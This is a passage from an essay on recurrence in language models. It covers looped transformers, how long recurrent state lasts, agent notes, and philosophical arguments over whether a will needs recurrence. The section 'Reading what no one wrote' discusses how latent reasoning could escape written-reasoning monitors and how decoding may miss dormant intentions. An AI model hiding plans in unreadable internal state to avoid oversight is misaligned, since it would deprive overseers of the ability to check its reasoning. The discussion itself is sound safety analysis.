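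Cai and colleagues also added the path to a finished model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics. It scored 39.9% on GSM8K, compared with 35.8% for the same model given the same extra training without the path. When the model is in use, the path adds at most about 8% to the computation per token, but it makes training two to four times slower. An ordinary transformer given that extra training time can overtake the small T²MLR on the standard language tests.

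*Latent Lattice Language Models*, by Duggal, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), gives each layer its own state, a stream of numbers that runs along the text and affects the layer's attention, its other computations and what it writes to the context cache. With 406 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens, their model reached a perplexity of 14.40, compared with 15.41 for a transformer of the same size. The streams also helped other designs, including Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which already carry a recurrent state. But models with the same number of parameters can take different amounts of compute to train, and the T²MLR results show how much that can matter.

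### Where the loops settle

If a looped model runs for long enough, its state may stop changing, which is called reaching a fixed point. For example, suppose the state s is a single number, the input e is 4, and each loop replaces s with 0.5s + e. Starting from 0, the state goes 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and approaches 8. Starting from 20, it goes 14, 11, 9.5, 8.75 and also approaches 8. The fixed point here depends on the input, not on the starting state. If the loop received the input only once, the state would approach zero.

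In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping all settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. The loop contains several layers, and each settles to its own fixed state, so the activations repeat the same cycle on every pass. The researchers also tested untrained networks, and none was stable unless it received the input again on every loop. In the converted Llama, the linear part of the update multiplies old content by at most 0.48 per loop, close to the 0.5 in the example.

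The state in these models usually settles, but not always. Geiping and colleagues found that for some tokens in Huginn, often in arithmetic questions, the state moved in a regular orbit. For others it drifted steadily in one direction, which they suggest might help the model count loops. The model produced the same kinds of path from different random starting states.

Researchers disagree about whether a looped model's state should settle. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that it should, because settling saves memory. An ordinary looped model stores separate keys and values for every loop. If the state has settled, the model can use the last loop's keys and values for every loop, and a model with five loops then needs a third of the memory. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model always trained with five loops and the full learning signal, this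 sharing cut accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6% to 21.2%. Models trained with varying numbers of loops and a shortened learning signal lost at most 0.4 points on average across several benchmarks.

Schwethelm and colleagues found that the shortened signal lowers the exponent in their formula from 0.46 to 0.38, which means that each loop contributes less. The two results are consistent, since another pass adds little to a state that has almost stopped changing.

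Sharing the cache also lets the first loop at a new token read what the last loop produced at earlier tokens, a path missing from the cup diagram. But Huang and colleagues prove that if every loop shrinks differences between states and runs long enough, a shared cache and separate caches lead to the same final state. In that ideal case, sharing the cache saves memory but doesn't add any ability to track changes.

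Attractor models are designed to find a fixed point, a state that a network would leave unchanged. In *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), an ordinary transformer first proposes an output, and a smaller network refines it. A solver searches for the smaller network's fixed point and stops when the remaining change is small enough. The memory needed for training does not grow with the number of refinements. A 770-million-parameter model of this kind outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as many tokens.

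Training with the loop moved the first proposal closer and closer to the fixed point. By the end, the rest of the network had learned to answer without the loop, so Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver and lose little accuracy.

They also tried the method on puzzles, where tiny recursive models, small networks that repeatedly refine a draft answer, had already done well (Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, 2025). An attractor model with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of a set of very hard sudokus and 93.1% of a set of hard mazes. The attractor model improved when it was made larger, whereas the earlier recursive models got worse. As in Sokoban, the network has access to the whole puzzle while it works.

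### A workspace that rebuilds itself

The workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found in ordinary transformers also forms in looped ones. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the same method to Ouro-2.6B and Huginn, treating each pass through a layer as a separate layer. They gave Ouro a sentence about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the method picked out words such as "footwear". In the second, third and fourth, it picked out "Italy", which appears nowhere in the text.

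However, Ouro doesn't carry the idea from loop to loop. It is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its results into something close to an output word, and the next loop works out "Italy" again. When Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in loops 2 to 4, the answer changed to match in 38% of trials, compared with 21% when they replaced it only in loop 2. In the failed loop 2 trials, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of loop 2, then fell to 44th as the original answer returned to first.

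Huginn's state holds information for about two loops, and anything older survives because the input keeps producing it again. An idea that appeared by the second or third loop stayed readable through all 16 loops of the experiment, but when Wang and Reid cut off the input from the ninth loop on, the right answer fell within one loop from a typical rank of 11th to 2,749th. When they instead replaced the input partway through with a prompt that differed by one word, the model gave the answer to the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when only the last few loops had received it.

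### Reading what no one wrote

When an ordinary transformer writes out its reasoning because it has too few layers, people can read the text, and a program can scan it for signs of a harmful plan. Loops and direct paths between tokens remove some of the need to write, so a model could do more of its reasoning in its internal state without writing it down. Geiping and colleagues hope that this latent reasoning will capture kinds of thought that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking. If it does, some of the reasoning may have no accurate written version that people could check.

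One reply is that written reasoning can also mislead, because a model may write a justification that played no part in its answer. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's intermediate loops agree with its final answers better than chains of thought do, which is some evidence that the loops produce the answer. But this agreement doesn't tell a reader the reasons for the answer, and a written chain at least offers some.

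A stronger reply is that researchers can decode the activations themselves, which partly worked in 2026. Wang and Reid applied the output layer directly to the state at the end of each Ouro loop. At 64–71% of positions, the layer's top choice was the token the model went on to produce. The figure was 1–7% in the middle of a loop and 15–25% across Huginn's loops. States were most readable where training had required them to predict a word, so a developer can make a looped model easier to read by training its states to do this.

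*Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026) used the same technique on models that run several hidden streams and predict from the last. With eight streams, the last had an average uncertainty of 2.09 bits, equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely tokens. Several earlier streams were above 3 bits, or more than eight tokens. In some examples, these earlier streams favoured associated words such as "Apollo" before the last stream produced the prediction. Lists of likely words don't show the argument for choosing one of them.

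Decoding can also make a state look emptier or less important than it is. When Wang and Reid asked the models to keep lists of 20 words in mind, their method found an average of 2.4 words in Ouro and 1.8 in Huginn. Another way of reading the same activations found twice as many. Removing one concept from Ouro's second loop left all 42 correct answers unchanged, but removing the ten most prominent directions left only six correct, so the loop mattered more than the first test suggested.

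The method also misses information that the model holds but is not using, because it measures how activations affect upcoming output. This includes dormant intentions, such as a plan to do something much later in a task. Written notes would show such a plan if the model wrote it down, but this method might detect it only once the model began to act on it.

### Second thoughts before speaking

Looping helps most with *revision*, because each loop processes the same input further. Wang and Reid asked Ouro what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, and counted the places in its activations where each idea appeared. "Euro", an obvious wrong answer, peaked at 259 in the second loop and fell to 188 by the last. "Italy" rose from 177 to 390, and the model answered "the Italian lira". The counts changed as the model kept computing, although the text stayed the same.

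In Bratman's terms, this is closer to deliberation than to changing an intention, because the model had not yet settled on an answer. Once it produces a token, the next token starts a new series of loops, and the model can correct the earlier token only by writing more. The Sokoban network, by contrast, could improve the same plan over several moves because its state carried over.

Extra loops are also of limited use. Ouro's fourth loop changed the most likely token at only about 8% of positions. Further loops don't help a model that has already settled, and they may make a model worse if it hasn't. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the perplexity of a model that always trained with five loops and the full learning signal rose by more than 25% when it ran for 64 loops.

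Ouro shows the active kind of *stability* that Makowski describes, at least for answers it can work out from the text. When researchers replaced its original answer, it restored that answer by working it out again. A choice that the text doesn't determine can't be recovered this way. If a looped model had picked 42 internally in a guessing game and that choice was replaced, further loops couldn't recover it, because nothing in the text would favour 42.

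The same problem means that the loop adds nothing to *persistence*. Huginn starts each token from new random numbers and settles into a state that depends on the input. Its context cache could still carry a hidden choice forward, as in any transformer. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state. This saved one or two loops, as one would expect if the model ends up in much the same state either way.

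The evidence for *control* is about as good in looped models as in ordinary transformers. Replacing a concept in all of Ouro's later loops redirected its answers nearly as often as the same change did in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger transformer without loops. The rate in Qwen3.6-27B was 42%.

T²MLR and the Latent Lattice are better candidates for persistence on the strict reading, because both carry activations from token to token without turning them into text. But their published results are mainly perplexities and test scores, which a model could reach by carrying useful context without ever holding a decision.

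## How long a recurrent state lasts

A recurrent state usually lasts for one text. When a new text begins, the program that runs the network normally sets the state to zero, so nothing the state held in one conversation affects the next. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) point out in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that starting from zero is the same as starting with no earlier text.

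### Saving, copying and undoing

The network doesn't require this reset. A program can save the state to disk and load it a week later, and the network will continue as if no time had passed. If the program has kept every token, including any private reasoning, it can also rebuild the state by running the network over the text again.

*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for calculating the size of a saved state. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a hybrid with 120 billion parameters, the recurrent layers hold 160 MiB per conversation, regardless of the conversation's length. A full copy also includes the attention layers' cache, which adds about 390 MiB at 100,000 tokens.

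Some systems already reuse saved states. Marconi, for example, stores the states of hybrid models so that a model doesn't have to reprocess opening text that several conversations share. Two conversations that start from the same saved state would both inherit any decision stored in it. This raises a problem about identity that is best considered alongside the question of whether a will needs recurrence.

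Going back to an earlier state is harder than copying the current one, because each update mixes new input into the old state and cannot easily be reversed. This is a problem in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the main model rejects some of them, it has to return to its state before the first rejected token. A transformer does this by dropping the rejected tokens' entries from the end of its cache. Programs for recurrent models have usually saved a full copy of the state after every drafted token, which takes time and memory.

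ReplaySSM instead keeps one older copy of the state, called a checkpoint, and a short list of the inputs since then. Suppose the state is a single number that halves at each step before the new input is added. The checkpoint is 8 and the next inputs are 1, 2 and 3. Updating step by step gives 5, 4.5 and 5.25. The same result comes directly from the checkpoint and the list:

0.125 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 5.25

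To undo the last input, the program leaves it out:

0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 4.5

In the experiments by Liou and colleagues, the list held up to 16 accepted inputs before the program merged them into a new checkpoint, after which the program could no longer undo them this way. With 256 conversations running at once, the method made ordinary text generation 1.20 to 1.47 times faster in four hybrid models, mainly because the program did not have to write out the whole state at every step.

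Undoing a step in this way differs from revising a decision, because the restored state contains no trace of what the program removed.

### Rounding errors

A computer stores each number in the state with limited precision, so every saved update can add a small error. If the state keeps a fraction α of its old value at each step, it also keeps that fraction of the old error. When every step adds the same error e, the total approaches e/(1 − α), which is 2e when α is 0.5, 100e when it is 0.99 and 1,000e when it is 0.999. The parts of a state that hold information longest therefore collect the most error.

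Liou and colleagues measured the effect by storing the state with only 4 bits per number instead of the usual 32. Average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell by 13 points. The drop was largest for long answers. For Nemotron 3 Super, 4-bit storage lowered accuracy by at most 2 points on the half of the questions with the shortest answers, but by 28 points on the quarter with the longest, which typically took about 61,000 tokens.

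Keeping two checkpoints removed most of this loss. The network read a 4-bit copy to produce its outputs, but the program computed each new checkpoint from a more precise one, so the errors in the 4-bit copy never entered later updates. With a 16-bit checkpoint for the updates, the average loss fell from 13 points to 2.4. In a separate test on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers compared next-token probabilities with those from 32-bit storage. After 128,000 tokens, the difference was 36 times smaller when the updates used a precise checkpoint.

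Even a single 8-bit checkpoint caused no clear loss of accuracy, so rounding at the precision these models normally use need not make a state useless over time. But more precise storage can't correct errors in the network's learned update rule.

### When states merge

A linear update can't have two separate attractors. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) extends this to sequences of inputs. Swapping two cups twice returns them to their original positions. Suppose a network represents the two arrangements of the cups by the numbers 1 and 3. If its updates are linear and the double swap leaves 1 and 3 unchanged, it must also leave every number between them unchanged. If an error moves the state from 1 to 1.2, the double swap leaves it at 1.2, and it doesn't correct any later errors either.

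If each double swap adds an error of 0.004 in the same direction, a state that began at 1 reaches 2 after 250 double swaps. It is then as close to 3 as to 1, so later layers can't recover which arrangement it represents. A nonlinear update can avoid this by pulling a state of 1.2 back towards 1 and a state of 2.8 back towards 3.

Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, addition modulo 6, and tracking shuffles of three objects. The table shows the longest tested sequence on which each network was still at least 90% accurate, first with one recurrent layer and then with two. A dash means the network didn't learn the task even at the training lengths.

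| Network | Update | Parity | Six-hour clock | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Linear | — / 60 | — / 60 | — / — |
| Mamba with negative factors | Linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | — / 100 | — / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Full matrix, gates that see only the input | Linear | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
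| Elman network with tanh | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Full matrix, gates that also see the state | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

These are the best results from a search over settings with three random starts each, so a typical training run may do worse. Parity is also an easy case for linear networks because each 1 in the input flips the sign of an error without making it larger. The two states can therefore stay apart for a long time without correction.

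To see what happens to errors, the researchers added random noise to the state at step 20 of the shuffling task. Both nonlinear networks reduced the disturbance to a tiny fraction of its size within tens of steps. The Mamba networks also reduced it, but by fading everything in the state, not just the error. The disturbance grew in the linear network with a full matrix.

That network still tracked shuffles for up to 1,000 steps, because the distances between its states grew along with the errors. Networks typically failed when the spread among states that stood for the same arrangement had become about as large as the smallest gap between states for different arrangements. The step at which the ratio of spread to gap first passed one half predicted well how long a network would last, with a correlation of 0.87 on a logarithmic scale.

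The nonlinear networks have what Makowski calls active stability, and they learned it from ordinary training on short sequences. But the experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, and nobody has shown the same correction in a large language model that holds a decision.

### Texts longer than any in training

A state can also become useless because the rest of the network was not trained on states like it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu examined published Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. In the smallest, with 130 million parameters, the numbers in the state were spread almost twice as widely after 8,192 tokens as after 2,048. Such models' predictions often got much worse beyond the training length.

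Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared predictions made with and without the earliest tokens. In the models that failed, those tokens had far too much influence, so the failure did not come from forgetting the beginning. The researchers conclude that training on short texts from a zero state exposes a network to only some of the states it will later reach, and that the network overfits to the states it encountered in training.

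They tested this by changing the starting state during a short period of extra training. Starting from random noise helped little, and even noise adjusted to resemble real states didn't fix the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Starting from the final state of an unrelated text worked for every model size. After 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, the models could read texts of 32,000 tokens without their predictions getting worse. After 500 steps, they could do so with 128,000 tokens. The extra training used texts no longer than those in the original training.

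This method, called state passing, reduced the influence of distant tokens, perhaps because the starting state had nothing to do with the text that followed and so taught the network to ignore old content. But it also improved answers to questions that depended on facts scattered through long texts, so the models still used some of what they had read earlier.

Training settings also affect how long a recurrent state lasts. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, gave a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 a little more training with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. The original model could find one planted item in texts of up to 8,000 tokens but never in texts of 16,000. After training with dropout in its usual place, the model succeeded in 12% of cases at 16,000 tokens and still failed at 32,000. With either of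 two versions that apply dropout later, after the network has rescaled the activations, it always succeeded at 16,000 tokens. At 32,000, it succeeded in 23% of cases with one version and 45% with the other.

A transformer in the same study failed once the text reached twice its training length, and dropout helped it too. Recurrent models can perform better than transformers on text longer than they were trained on. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares models that write text in blocks and were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. At about twice that length, the attention model retrieved 12% of planted items, the hybrid 53% and Mamba 76%. At 16 times the length, the attention model retrieved none and Mamba 22%.

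Adding attention to a recurrent network doesn't necessarily protect its state. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that training the attention and the recurrent part together can leave the recurrent part with a rule that works only at sequence lengths seen in training, and that training the attention later can help.

Some information never gets into the state properly. If the question comes before the data, a network has to store only the item asked for, so the size of its state shouldn't be a problem. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this by naming a person and then giving Mamba-2 models a long phonebook. The models often failed to return that person's number. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on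 long phonebooks.

This happens because how strongly each layer stores a token depends only on the activations that reach that layer. Without the label, those activations did not clearly identify an entry as the one requested until nearly ten layers in, and the gates that control storage took several more layers to respond. By then, important earlier layers had already treated the entry like any other. Making the gates open wider at the digits of the right number made the model almost perfectly accurate. A decision could be lost in the same way if its importance became clear only in a network's later layers.

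### States that train during use

In some designs, the state is a small network that keeps training while the model is in use. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) describes a layer that trains a new sequence of weights for every input. These weights count as state here because they change from step to step, while the weights of the surrounding model stay fixed. *GradLev* (2026) calls the changing weights fast weights and the fixed ones slow weights.

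The simplest version is already familiar. Let the small network be a table M that should return the value v when given the key k. Its error is half the squared distance between Mk and v, and one step of training with step size β gives

M_t = M_{t-1} − β(M_{t-1}k_t − v_t)k_tᵀ

This is DeltaNet's update with the table's rows and columns swapped, so DeltaNet in effect trains its table as it processes input. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) likewise treats DeltaNet and other linear recurrences as networks whose fast weights store earlier tokens for use in processing later ones.

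Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replace the table with a network that can have several layers. It follows

U_t = η_t U_{t-1} − θ_t G_t

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t-1} + U_t

G is the gradient of the memory's error on the new token. It is large when the memory predicts the token's value badly, so the researchers call it surprise. Surprising tokens change the memory most. U carries part of that change into the next steps, so the memory also records what follows a surprising token. If η is 0.5, half of the change carries over to the next step and a quarter to the one after. The factor α makes old content fade. The model computes η, θ and α from its input.

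Titans combines this memory with attention over recent text and a set of learned vectors that stay fixed during use. Behrouz and colleagues report that it can handle more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) explains that the results were hard to reproduce because the researchers hadn't published their code and had left several design choices unclear.

Such a memory carries forward associations between keys and values. These could include a decision, but the training rule doesn't specially protect decisions from fading or from new input. The user can change the memory only by giving the model more text, unless the program lets someone edit the numbers directly. The memory normally lasts no longer than any other recurrent state. *ATLAS* (2025) uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test-time training" because what the memory has learned typically doesn't carry over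 once the program clears it.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare today's language models to people with a form of amnesia that prevents new long-term memories. Like someone who remembers the distant past and is aware of the present moment but retains nothing new, a language model has only its training data and its current text to draw on. They propose a model called Hope, in which some parts of the memory update often and others rarely. The fast parts adapt quickly but soon lose information, while the slow parts retain more and can help restore some of what was lost. They tested Hope on learning new languages and answering questions about new documents. A slow memory of this kind might also preserve decisions, but these tests measure knowledge and skill, so they don't show whether it would.

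### Notes and files

A memory that keeps training can overwrite what it learned earlier. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) gives this as a reason to store some records separately and write them only once. Agents, programs that let a language model carry out tasks with tools, also store information separately when they keep notes in files. The private notepad that let models host hangman is a small example.

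*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a long task from a long-lived setting. A long task ends when the agent reaches its goal. A long-lived setting includes preferences, decisions and procedures that affect many tasks and outlast the one that produced them. For example, writing one report is a single task, but if the user also asks for the same format in future, the agent has to store that instruction for later reports.

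Notes can therefore record decisions explicitly, along with the reasons for them. This helps because a fixed-size state may keep a decision but lose the information the network would need to revise it. But recording a decision doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it. "Use supplier B" is a decision only if the agent reads the line in later runs and treats the question as settled. If the agent weighs the suppliers again each time, the line is only a piece of evidence.

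Notes also go out of date. Dou and colleagues want agents to check for outdated notes between tasks, not just when one causes trouble. In one of their examples, a single failure doesn't show that a stored procedure is obsolete, but repeated failures after a change in the software it uses are good evidence that it is. This resembles Bratman's view that people need habits for noticing when to reconsider a plan. But Dou and colleagues are proposing how to organise such agents, and they don't establish that current agents have good habits for this.

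People can easily read and change a file, but not a recurrent state. A user can correct a preference, a developer can delete a plan, and another program can alter either without the model processing any reason for the change. On its next run, the model may follow the new text as readily as the old.

### Time scales

The table compares the places where a model could keep a decision, based on how current systems normally use them. Fast weights belong in the second row because programs usually clear them with the rest of the state.

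| Where | How long it lasts | What ends it | Who or what can change it | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at one token | One pass through the layers, unless something stores them | The next token | The network's own computation | Intermediate results, such as a half-finished sum |
| Recurrent state | One text or conversation | A reset, fading, overwriting or accumulated error | New input and the learned update rule | A running value, facts, or a plan like those in the Sokoban network |
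| Notes and files | Days or years | Deletion, or a program that stops loading them | The agent, its users and other programs | Facts, decisions and reasons, in words |
| Weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | A new version | Training | General knowledge, skills and lasting tendencies |

A program could save recurrent states for years too, but they would be tied to one version of the model, because the numbers in a state have meaning only with the weights trained to process them. A retrained model may process the same numbers differently, but it can still use a decision written in words.

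## Whether a will needs recurrence

A file can store a decision for years without recurrence, so a will may not need a recurrent state. Recurrence might be part of what a will is, or it might only be the most practical way to build one.

### Deliberation as a process

The case for recurrence starts from the experience of deliberating. Someone considering a job offer thinks about the salary, remembers a sick parent, and then sees the salary differently. Each thought changes the state in which the next one begins. Mozer and colleagues describe both the brain and the mind as a state that evolves from its own previous value and outside influences. In a single pass through a transformer, no layer receives its own output as input. A philosopher might conclude that the network can produce the answer a deliberator would reach without deliberating.

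Mozer and colleagues argue more narrowly that only a recurrent model can apply an arbitrary update rule for an unlimited number of steps, and few decisions need that. A transformer that reasons in writing also has a state that acts on itself, because it reads its own text back. Anyone who thinks this loop doesn't count has to explain why it matters that the state passes through text.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) offer a possible reason in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*. They call language models stateless because the prompt only carries earlier text forward, and they say an agent's apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises or cuts that text. On this view, the agent infers its decision from a transcript rather than remembering it, like a person who finds a diary in their own handwriting and works out what they must have been planning.

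However, this objection applies to recurrent language models too. The text they have read determines their state, so a program could rebuild an LSTM's state from the same transcript.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) makes the worry about transcripts more precise by distinguishing information that an agent can retrieve from information that is active when it acts. Suppose an agent has to book a flight that costs under £300, avoids overnight travel and arrives by Friday. Its prompt contains the price limit at one step, the ban on overnight travel at the next and the deadline at the third. If someone asks about each constraint at the right step, the agent answers correctly. But whichever step it books the flight at, it will ignore the other two constraints.

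They propose two scores for this. The weak score is the share of work periods in which every constraint is active at some step, and the strong score is the share in which all of them are active at the same step. If each of three constraints is active at some step in all ten periods, but all three are active at the same step in only two, the weak score is 1 and the strong score is 0.2.

A low strong score is a serious problem for a will, since a decision has to affect the action at the time it happens. But a program can raise the score without recurrence by putting the whole plan into every prompt. A recurrent network can also score badly if its state keeps the price limit but overwrites the deadline.

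Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require much more of an agent than an internal state. In their view, an agent produces and maintains itself, gets its own norms from doing so, and is the main source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and metabolism, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it moves itself towards the sugar. A language model depends on people to build and maintain it, its training goal came from outside, and it runs only when prompted. They add that it has no internal state, and compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

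Yet they describe those notes as a way for him to regain his lost agency. They also concede that feeding a model's output back into it is a "powerful form of recursion" that makes the model more of a source of its own behaviour. A recurrent state would help with this condition but not with the other two. The Sokoban network carries a plan in its state, but it doesn't maintain itself, and researchers chose its rewards. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, an LSTM and a transformer fail to be agents for nearly the same reasons, which have more to do with lacking the properties of living things than with lacking recurrence.

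### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List thinks a machine could have free will without any special architecture. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it can take more than one course of action. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

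List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. He adapts this method from Daniel Dennett, but List treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent.

The condition about alternatives seems to rule out any deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a program picks a secret word by checking a counter that runs from 0 to 99, with even numbers giving "planet" and odd numbers "puzzle". Someone who knows the counter's value knows which word the program will pick. But the description "the program is about to choose a word" fits all hundred values, so at that level both words are possible.

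A critic could object that this is just ignorance of detail, and that a tossed coin would have alternatives in the same sense. List accepts that many systems look indeterministic when described coarsely. On his account the coin still lacks free will, because attributing goals to it doesn't help explain its behaviour.

Causal control requires that the person would not have acted without the intention, and that they would have acted with the same intention in similar circumstances. List's example is raising an arm to vote yes in a committee. The intention to vote yes meets both conditions. The exact state of every neuron fails the first, because if one neuron had fired slightly differently, the person would still have had the intention and raised the arm.

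The transformer language model GPT-OSS 120B is a useful test case when it hosts hangman with a private notepad. A natural explanation of its replies is that it has "planet" as its word and aims to answer correctly. Other words were available when the game began. There is also good evidence that the notepad's contents control the replies, since the model rarely hosted consistently without them.

So a transformer with a notepad comes close to meeting List's conditions, but he denies free will to a chess computer and a thermostat because simple mechanical rules explain them just as well as treating them as agents would. A ten-line program that stored a word and checked letters against it could also host hangman perfectly, so hosting the game is not by itself a reason to treat the host as an agent. That reason would have to come from the rest of what the model does, if it is too varied for any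 simple rule to explain.

List leaves open whether any current system qualifies. Frank Martela, who uses similar criteria, concluded in 2025 that agents built on large language models already have what he calls functional free will.

Defenders of recurrence can reply that a system could meet List's conditions in a single moment. List holds that a system has free will whenever it is in a phase of making choices, and he compares the wait between prompts to an animal's hibernation. A system that chose sensibly at every step but never kept a decision could therefore pass. Bratman's traveller must do more, because on Sunday he must still be following the plan he made earlier. List also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats. Such a drone would have to retain something from day to day, but List doesn't say where it would be stored.

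### The unfolding argument

Consciousness researchers have had a similar dispute about recurrence. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory assigns every system a number, φ, that measures how much its parts act on one another as a whole. A purely feedforward network always has a φ of zero, so the theory implies that it has no experience.

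In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue against both theories using the mathematical fact that for any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to any degree of accuracy. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report, and a report is an output. If the two networks give the same reports, no such experiment can show that only the recurrent one is conscious. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or scientifically untestable. Critics answer that measurements of brain activity can also count as evidence.

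An unrolled network is the easiest way to see how the argument applies to the will. If a guessing game never lasts more than seven guesses, seven copies of a network in a row give the same answers as one network used seven times. So behaviour over a period fixed in advance can't require recurrence.

The unrolled network also has much of the same internal organisation. It contains every state in the sequence, but passes each one to the next copy instead of back to the same neurons. If an experimenter changes the secret number from 42 to 17 after the third guess, the later answers change in the same way in both networks. The decision persists and controls the answers in both, although in the unrolled network it moves to new neurons at each step.

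A lookup table could produce the same behaviour by listing a separate answer for every possible series of guesses, but it would have no stored number for anyone to change. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, therefore argue that comparing two systems should include how each responds to changes in its internal parts. They are writing about consciousness, but the same point applies to the test of control. By this standard, even the unrolled network isn't a perfect match, because permanent damage to one neuron affects every later step in the recurrent network but only one copy of that neuron in the unrolled one.

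Some internal differences have little to do with decisions. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two networks of four noisy units that each pass on one bit over two steps. In one network, every unit depends on the other three, and φ is 0.28 bits. The other is a chain in which each link copies the bit correctly with probability 0.697, and φ is zero. The chain gives the right answer if both links copy correctly or both get it wrong:

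0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578

The more integrated network is right equally often, so its higher φ does not make it any better at keeping the bit.

The unfolding argument also doesn't account for the size of the feedforward copy. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, point out that an unrolled network can be too deep to build. An Elman network with 20 neurons has 400 recurrent weights. Unrolled for 1,000 steps, it has 20,000 neurons, and about 400,000 such weights if every copy stores its own. The unrolled network cannot run past step 1,000, but the original can. A lookup table for the parity of 30 bits needs 2^30 entries, or about a billion. *Consciousness* (2014), which defends integrated information theory, accepts that feedforward equivalents exist but notes that they generally need many more units and work only up to a maximum number of steps.

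A recurrent network can also spend more time on harder problems. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe an image-recognition network that stopped once it was confident enough. By changing the required confidence, researchers could make it about as accurate as any of three feedforward networks, with the same average amount of computation. A transformer can also spend longer on a hard choice by writing more.

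Even when a feedforward equivalent exists, training may not find it. In experiments in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), an LSTM tracked simpler kinds of change without error on sequences longer than any it had trained on. Transformers did so on at most three sequences in a thousand. When tracking shuffles of five objects, transformers got at most 14.4% of 40-step sequences entirely right, even though they had trained on that length. The LSTM also became less accurate on this task as the sequences got longer, so recurrence made it easier to learn a rule that keeps working on longer sequences but did not guarantee it.

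In a reply to their critics, *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) say that integrated information theory leaves consciousness with no causal power. A theory of the will with a similar result would fail, because a decision that never affected an action would not pass the test of control. Anyone who thinks that a will must be recurrent therefore has to name something that recurrence enables a system to do. The best candidate is that a recurrent network can keep and revise a decision for longer than anyone planned for. But a transformer that writes notes can do this too, as long as a program keeps the notes.

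### From experience to the will

The evidence for recurrent processing theory comes from vision. According to Doerig and colleagues, when people saw a figure, signals from higher areas raised activity in an early visual area after about 100 milliseconds. This rise did not occur when a second image masked the figure or when people were under anaesthesia. If the theory is right, it may rule out experience in a network without feedback, but it isn't directly about whether such a network could hold a decision.

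*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) is also about experience. Chalmers considers six features that language models of the time seemed to lack and that consciousness might require, including recurrent processing, a global workspace and unified agency. He thinks it reasonable to give each at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary. If the six were independent, the chance that none is necessary would be at most (2/3)^6, about 9%. They aren't independent, and he warns against taking the numbers too seriously.

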